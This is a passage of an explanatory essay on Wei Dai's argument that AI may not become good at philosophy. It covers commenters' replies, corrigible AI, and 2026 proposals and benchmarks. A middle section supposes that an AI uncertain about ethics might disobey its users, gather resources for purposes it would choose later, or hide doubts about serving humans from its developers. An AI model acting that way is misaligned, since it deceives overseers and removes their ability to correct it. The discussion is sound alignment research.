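Dai names causes that could affect several routes. Competition leaves less time to solve philosophical problems in advance, makes a long pause harder to arrange, and pushes companies to give users whatever they ask for. Flaws in human judgment could spoil any route that relies on people to do the thinking, including the long reflection and corrigible AI.

The routes could also help each other. A long pause would give people time to work on metaphilosophy, and Dai had noted in 2013 that an AI design might combine several approaches. Researchers can study all five routes at once, but they cannot build every combination into the same AI. For example, an AI that overrides its users' corrupted values, as one built on Dai's hybrid approach might, is not fully corrigible to those users. The argument shows that nobody should count on any particular route, but not that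 all five will probably fail.

### Whether the list is complete and the standard too high

A commenter called Shmi objected that when people say there are only so many ways to do something, they usually lack imagination. Dai replied that he had listed only the ways he and others had thought of, and had asked for more. He added that if people work on a problem for some time and every plausible approach looks hard, that is evidence the problem is hard.

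Shmi admitted perhaps misreading Wei Dai as nearly certain that there were no other ways, and agreed that repeated failure is a sign of difficulty. In physics, Shmi's own field, researchers who had succeeded with electromagnetism tried to develop a similar quantum theory of gravity, but had made very little progress half a century later.

But Shmi also gave an example of a theory that succeeded despite an unsolved problem in its foundations. Calculations in quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons, seemed to break down at very high energies, and Soviet physicists rejected the whole approach for years because of this. Others worked around the difficulty, and the theory became the most precise in physics even though, in Shmi's view, it is still mathematically inconsistent. Shmi suspected that AI alignment could make similar progress without settling all the philosophy. The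 comparison has a weakness, because physicists could tell from experiments that their theory was working, while philosophers have no comparable way to tell whether they can safely ignore a gap.

Other readers suggested additions to the list. One commenter, greylag, thought progress in AI might make the philosophical problems easier, just as computer tournaments between simple strategies had helped people think about cooperation. Gordon Seidoh Worley replied that such examples had made existing ideas clearer to more people without making the hard questions any easier. Another commenter, avturchin, proposed never acting on a philosophical answer in a way that people could not reverse. This would avoid the worst mistakes but might waste enormous opportunities. In 2013, Dai had himself suggested that any superintelligence might naturally become good at philosophy. He had left this possibility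 off the list because he saw no way to be confident of it in advance.

William_S suggested that people might need only a little philosophy for a pretty good future, and that the really hard questions might matter only for the best possible one. Dai conceded that there was a significant chance of this, but he did not want to rely on it when trying to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. William_S explained that by "pretty good" he meant something like the descendants of humans living happy lives, even if they missed the vast opportunities Dai had described in *Beyond Astronomical Waste*. He agreed that people had a reason to put more effort into philosophy, because they might otherwise lose a great deal of value, but not that a pretty good future was doomed without enormous philosophical progress.

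Dai asked about the danger that AI would corrupt people's values, which could spoil even a modest future. More philosophical progress was one of the few ways he saw to prevent this. William_S saw a similar problem with consciousness. If everyone moves into a simulation and the programs feel nothing, no one is living a happy life. Still, a society might need to get nearly all such questions right to reach the best possible future, but only a few to reach a pretty good one.

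### Could corrigible AI help with the rest?

Rohin Shah made the most detailed case against Dai's pessimism, first in late 2018 and again in the comments on the 2019 post. He saw the problem as mainly one of human coordination. He argued that an AI that is trying to help the people who run it can help them solve metaphilosophy if they think they need to, but he saw little hope of building one that would help solve it against their wishes if they don't. With the AI's help, people who no longer had to worry about food, shelter and disease could take their time and make progress. Shah therefore favoured persuading people, for example through more public writing about what humanity should do before it uses the resources of space.

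He doubted that researchers could find a technical substitute. If people would endorse on reflection the way an AI protects their values, then building an AI that tries to do what they want should be enough. If they would not endorse it, he could not see how the AI would know what to do or why anyone would use it.

Dai's answer was an AI that could help with philosophical questions at least as much as with technical ones. Its users could ask whether a new technology was likely to corrupt them, or whether a persuasive moral argument was sound or merely manipulative. They would want such an AI, but developers would have to give it the skill to answer these questions as well as good intentions.

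Dai also asked why people who could coordinate so well would not simply delay AI until researchers had solved alignment. Shah replied that AI development was already under way and hard to interrupt, whereas people had not yet settled into ways of using advanced AI. He also thought it was easier to agree on rules that would apply only in the future. Dai pointed out that AI had once been new too, and people had not agreed to stop it then. Shah said he would be a little surprised if someone changed his intuition within half an hour, but not if they refuted his reasons for it.

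In February 2019 Shah drafted a comment on Dai's post for his newsletter about alignment research. He called the problem real and neglected but was not sure how important it was. He was most optimistic that the route through corrigible AI would "just work". Dai replied that this route also needs a way to prevent both accidental and deliberate value corruption. Shah agreed that good overseers with corrigible AI might not prevent deliberate manipulation, which he thought people should tackle through policy and better incentives. He was less worried about accidental corruption, because overseers who cared about philosophy would know that their values might drift and could tell the AI to be careful.

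Dai asked who those overseers would be. If companies compete for customers, their AIs will have to satisfy ordinary users, many of whom will not be careful. If the AIs answer to the companies instead, a few people will gain enormous power, which might corrupt them. Shah agreed that this was a problem. Dai added that a cautious AI would keep asking its overseer what to do, and the questions might change the overseer's values. Shah suggested that the AI could hold back the risky questions until people, with its help, understood value corruption better.

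He then asked why people could not use corrigible AI to help solve metaphilosophy or develop Dai's hybrid approach. Dai answered that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem. If people have made little progress on it by the time AI reaches human level, AI may not help much with it either, and it will meanwhile be speeding up technology. Shah said that whether corrigible AI could help with hard philosophy was "definitely a crux" for him, meaning that the answer could change his mind.

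They also disagreed about whether AI would widen the gap between technology and philosophy. Shah suggested that AI might have more room to improve on humans in philosophy than in engineering, because humans are only barely capable of philosophy, though he called this intuition fragile and probably wrong. He also noted that much philosophical writing is freely available for training. Dai guessed that there were at least ten times as many scientific and engineering papers. He thought it mattered more that developers can check technical work against experiments, which lets them push AI hard to do well at it without the AI going far wrong. He also expected companies to spend more on technical ability because customers would pay more for it. Shah accepted the point about experiments for AI trained directly on either kind of work, but he did not think it settled the matter if AI improved less directly,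 for example by learning from human reasoning.

Shah's main reason for optimism was that developers seemed likely to produce AI in much the way that evolution produced humans, by training general systems that pick up many abilities at once. Such an AI might have a human mix of strengths and weaknesses. Dai agreed that this could make things turn out well, even if nobody solved metaphilosophy first. Humans had become able to do philosophy for reasons no one understood, and AI might do the same, but he thought it was risky to count on that. Shah called this a strong argument for Dai's position. He remained optimistic but had removed the optimistic remark from his newsletter because he did not have good arguments for it.

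Dai also worried about an AI that seemed able to help with philosophy. He asked how people would know whether it was helping them or leading them astray if they didn't understand what makes philosophical reasoning succeed.

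## Can AI be made good at philosophy? Dai's later writing and the replies, 2023–2026

By 2023 Dai was no longer making much progress on metaphilosophy by himself, and he wanted to know why hardly anyone had joined him. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, he wrote that he had listened to every recent podcast on AI risk he could find, and nobody had mentioned the subject. He also described the views of four people he knew, without naming them. One expected the first very capable AI to gain a big lead, create emulations of human brains and leave the philosophy to them. Another was confident in an idea for making AI philosophically competent but was too busy to publish it. A third kept metaphilosophy at the back of their mind while working on other things, and the fourth thought it was important but felt better suited to working on intent alignment.

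Connor Leahy, an AI safety researcher who was then building a company, explained in the comments why he rarely worked on the subject although he cared about it. He thought people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning unless they keep testing themselves against reality. In his view, just as physicists build particle accelerators and space telescopes to understand the fundamentals of physics, people who want to understand the fundamentals of philosophy should found institutions, build technology, try to persuade others, and learn from their failures.

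Dai asked which philosophical questions anyone had ever cleared up using Leahy's method. The method suits questions where a wrong answer leads to a visible failure. For example, a founder who misjudges what motivates people will lose staff. But a founder can't use it to find out whether a simulated brain has experiences, because a company staffed by simulations would perform the same either way.

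Leahy also suspected there might be no correct way to do philosophy, just as he thought there were no correct preferences. Dai had considered this possibility and wished more people would study it. Another reader thought it would make the problem more urgent, because if there is no right method for an AI to discover, people have to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before they hand decisions to AIs smarter than themselves.

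Leahy objected on practical grounds that everyone might soon be dead without rapid progress on regulation and technical safety, so metaphilosophy would have to wait. Dai answered that extinction may not be the worst outcome. Speaking selfishly, he was a bit more afraid of surviving into a dystopia run by an AI that was aligned only in a narrow technical sense.

### Whether alignment gets in the way of philosophy

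Dai had long worried that developers would build an aligned AI but fail to make it good at philosophy. In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, he argues that the two goals may work against each other.

To align an AI with human values, a researcher needs to understand what values are, which is a metaethical question that philosophers have not settled. Dai concludes that a competent alignment researcher today, whether human or AI, should be uncertain about the answer. But an AI with this uncertainty can't be sure that it ought to serve human wishes, because on several plausible theories it sometimes ought not to.

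Dai's clearest example is moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. If it is true, an AI should presumably follow those facts even when its users want something else. Dai expects such conflicts because many people reason badly about ethics. On another theory, your real values are whatever you would endorse after learning more and thinking everything through. An AI's real values would then be whatever it would endorse after doing the same, which might not match what any human would endorse.

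Suppose an AI gives moral realism a 20% probability and thinks that, if realism is true, a particular instruction has a 50% chance of being wrong. It should then put at least a 10% probability on the instruction being wrong, even if no other theory implies that it is wrong.

Dai thinks a wise person who is very unsure about morality should gather generally useful resources, avoid moral catastrophes, and wait to decide how to use the resources until someone has solved moral philosophy. He argues that a wise AI would seemingly do the same for itself. Many alignment researchers would be alarmed by an AI that gathered resources for purposes it planned to choose later.

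Training an AI to be aligned may discourage any reasoning that leads to these doubts. The AI might come to believe firmly that there are no moral facts, since that view gives it the least reason to question its service to humans. Or it might profess uncertainty about metaethics but never apply it to its own values. It might then be unable to think properly about whether AIs have interests that people ought to respect. Dai also suggests that an AI might conclude that it should be uncertain about serving humans, then hide that conclusion from its developers.

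*Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, by Dale and Saad, examines a related difficulty. The premise of an evolutionary debunking argument is that people have their moral beliefs because those beliefs helped their ancestors reproduce, whether or not they were true, and the conclusion is that people have little reason to trust them. Dale and Saad point out that such arguments support drastic changes to human values, and that an approach to alignment is incomplete if it cannot handle them. An AI that finds one convincing might abandon the values its developers gave it, but an AI trained to reject all such arguments can't judge them on their merits.

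Dai assumes that an AI's philosophical beliefs can influence its motives, which he thinks is true of AI now and for the foreseeable future. But doubt doesn't have to lead to disobedience. A judge may doubt that a law is just and still apply it, because a legal system where all judges followed their private convictions would be worse. An AI might accept correction for a similar reason, especially if it suspects that its training left it with errors it can't see.

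Dai finds this hard to justify for an AI that is more competent than its overseers, since they would often be wrong about very important matters. But the AI would first have to know that it was more competent. Unless it understands what makes philosophical reasoning succeed, it may be no better than people at judging its own competence. Dai presents no experiments, and he is unsure how far the argument should lower his hopes.

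A commenter asked why one AI should do all of these jobs. One system could do philosophical research without any sense of itself as an agent. Another could use that research to make plans for people or institutions, and a third could just follow instructions. The commenter was not sure whether Dai's conflict would remain if the jobs were divided this way.

It would probably return when someone used the research. Suppose the research system concludes that its owners' plan for settling space is a moral disaster. The planning system could act on this conclusion against the owners' wishes, ignore it, or report it to them. If it reports the conclusion, the owners stay in charge, but they have to judge an argument they may not be able to follow.

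In another discussion, a philosopher who works full-time on AI safety made Dai a similar suggestion. A corrigible assistant with no philosophical views of its own could map all the possible answers to a question, with the most serious objections to each and the replies to those objections. Human philosophers can spend their lives filling in one small part of such a map.

Dai replied that the number of arguments grows exponentially, and nobody knows how many a person has to consider before a question is settled. If every argument drew three replies, the tenth round of replies alone would contain 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Someone has to choose which lines of argument to pursue, and that already takes good philosophical judgment. Philosophers who have read the same literature also reach different conclusions, so a bigger map of the arguments might not bring them closer to agreement.

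### Illegible problems and the case for a pause

Late in 2025 Dai wrote about what he calls "illegible" safety problems. Forethought, a research organization that interviewed him in June 2026, describes them as crucially important problems that almost nobody is aware of. A company may delay a product because of a danger its managers understand, but not because of one they have never heard of. Dai therefore wants philosophers to explain these problems to AI researchers and decision-makers, which he thinks is probably a better use of their time than trying to solve them. In the same period he warned alignment researchers not to rely on metaethical theories of their own. He took the warning from cryptography, where experts tell programmers never to protect anything important with a cipher they invented themselves. He welcomes new theories but does not want anyone to build a powerful system that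 depends on one before others have thoroughly reviewed it. He would prefer alignment methods that lead to an acceptable outcome whichever of the current theories is true. The alternative he describes is to solve metaphilosophy so convincingly that everyone accepts the solution, though he does not think this is very likely. If both look too hard, he wants researchers to tell their employers, governments and the public. He also recommends supporting a pause in AI development.

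The pause might have to be long. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai suggests that people may have to solve metaphilosophy to defend themselves against manipulation by AI, and that this could take at least several decades. He also compares AI companies, which employ hardly any professional philosophers, to a company trying to build a fusion reactor with engineers but no physicists. One commenter replied that no pause of useful length was politically achievable. Another said a few decades might not be enough for problems people have been trying to solve for centuries.

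A different objection is that people should pause later, when AI can help with the philosophy. One of Dai's correspondents thought a later pause might be ten times as useful. Dai saw no reason to have only one pause, since an early one would make a later one easier to arrange. He also feared that by then AI would be much better at mathematics, science and persuasion than at philosophy, and so would speed up the wrong things.

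### The hopeful case

A pause is less urgent if AI is likely to become good at philosophy anyway. Matthew Adelstein, who blogs about ethics as Bentham's Bulldog, wrote *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026) as a visiting scholar at Forethought. He estimates a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. He also thinks that AIs that fail to find the right answers will probably still get closer to them than humans do. His 60% estimate is about what is possible at any date and with enough effort, so Dai could accept it and still doubt that companies in a hurry would build such an AI.

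One of Adelstein's reasons is that evolution produced creatures who can do philosophy, although it selected only for reproduction. Developers will be aiming more directly at clear thinking, so he expects them to do better. Evolution's success is weaker evidence if humans were lucky, which Dai had called a possibility in 2010. Adelstein also points out that philosophy needs few experiments, so AI might advance it quickly while the sciences wait for lab results. Dai has raised the same possibility, although he more often expects philosophy to fall behind.

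In Adelstein's most modest scenario, future models resemble extremely sharp human philosophers. Joe Carlsmith, also a philosopher, describes a similar goal in the title of his essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026). Such AIs would be better at finding objections and stating claims precisely, but they might disagree about the hardest questions, as human philosophers do. Adelstein expects that people would still lose most of the value the future could have had, but he prefers this to leaving the decisions to people who hardly think about philosophy.

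Dai is wary of this kind of comparison because AIs may give different people very different answers. When a correspondent wrote that today's Claude reasons better about philosophy than Elon Musk does, Dai asked whether anyone knew what answers Musk was getting about philosophy from Grok, his own company's AI.

Adelstein proposes what he calls an escalating ladder to get AIs beyond the human level at philosophy. Human philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, regardless of their conclusions, and developers use the grades to improve the AIs. The improved AIs then grade the next generation, and so on. The plan depends on people being able to recognize better philosophy than they can produce. Adelstein thinks they can, because it is easier to see that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit is doing excellent work than to match it.

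That may not hold at every level. In a LessWrong discussion, one commenter compared philosophy to chess. To confirm that a move is the best available, you have to work out the consequences of that move and every alternative, which is as hard as finding the best move. Judging a philosophical argument may be similar if you have to consider every possible counterargument. Mistakes could also build up. If each generation had a 5% chance of picking up a fault that all later ones inherited, the chance of at least one such fault after ten generations would be about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Forethought's list of topics for its interview with Adelstein includes interviewer Fin Moorhouse's doubts about whether this kind of repeated self-evaluation works well enough.

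Adelstein thinks a plan from the researcher Carl Shulman may be the most promising. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways, for instance with some giving more weight to intuition or simplicity than others. They would test each AI on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics and forecasting, and then ask the most successful AIs about philosophy.

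Suppose the winner strongly prefers simple theories, and someone asks it whether enough mild headaches could be worse than one person's agony. It might say yes, because adding up all the pain is the simplest rule, while an AI that trusted intuitions about particular cases might say no. The winner's forecasting record helps to decide between these answers only if the habits that make forecasts accurate also lead to moral truth. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that they may not, and that an AI which starts from the wrong moral intuitions might only become more consistent as it reasons.

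He suggests using several methods and trusting them where they agree. Agreement would be good evidence if the methods were likely to make different mistakes, but weaker evidence if all the AIs had learned their intuitions from the same human writing.

### What AI's progress in mathematics says about philosophy

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

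Models have done less well at judging research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose between two AI safety proposals and compared their choices with experts' labels for 92 pairs. The best model matched the experts on 60% of the pairs, against an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would average about 50%, and on 92 pairs it would score between about 40% and 60% roughly 19 times out of 20, so even the best model's result is at the edge of what chance would usually produce. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* and found two newer models near chance and one below it. The sample is too small to show that models got worse, but the newer ones showed no improvement on this test.

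Shulman's plan works only if skill at checkable questions carries over to questions that can't be checked, and these results give a weak reason to doubt that it will. They are also relevant to the escalating ladder, which requires AIs that can recognize good work when nobody knows the right answers.

But judging safety proposals is only a rough stand-in for philosophy. Researchers can eventually test the predictions in many proposals by carrying out the work. The labels record experts' opinions, so a model that disagrees with them might sometimes be right. In philosophy, experts may disagree so much that nobody could produce useful labels for the most important questions. The test also measures only how well a model evaluates ideas, not whether it can come up with a new argument or change its standards after reading one, which are the other two parts of philosophical reasoning in Dai's 2019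 description.

The contrast with mathematics fits Dai's 2016 prediction that computers would be late to help with moral philosophy, but his reason, that people don't understand how they do it, has held up less well. Language models have learned to translate and hold conversations, which people also do without being able to explain how. Dai's later explanation is more convincing. He argues that AI training needs either huge amounts of data or fast and cheap feedback, and that philosophy lacks both.

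Dai thinks AI might even slow philosophy down. An AI that is better at sounding convincing than at being right could fill the debate with bad arguments, or persuade people that their own bad ideas are good. Something like this could happen even with models that many philosophers find helpful.

Some users already find AI useful for philosophy. Wiblin's list of topics from his February 2026 interview with Will MacAskill includes how "absurdly useful" ChatGPT is for analytic philosophy. Adelstein rates current models' answers above those of most undergraduates but somewhat below those of doctoral students and professional philosophers. These are users' impressions, and a model can be very useful for finding objections without being able to tell which of them is decisive.

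A more direct test would be to train a model only on texts from before 1963, when Gettier published his paper on knowledge, and see whether it could find his counterexamples by itself. Researchers could repeat this with other theories that philosophers later gave up. They could not test a model this way on consciousness or metaethics, because nobody has the answers to check it against.
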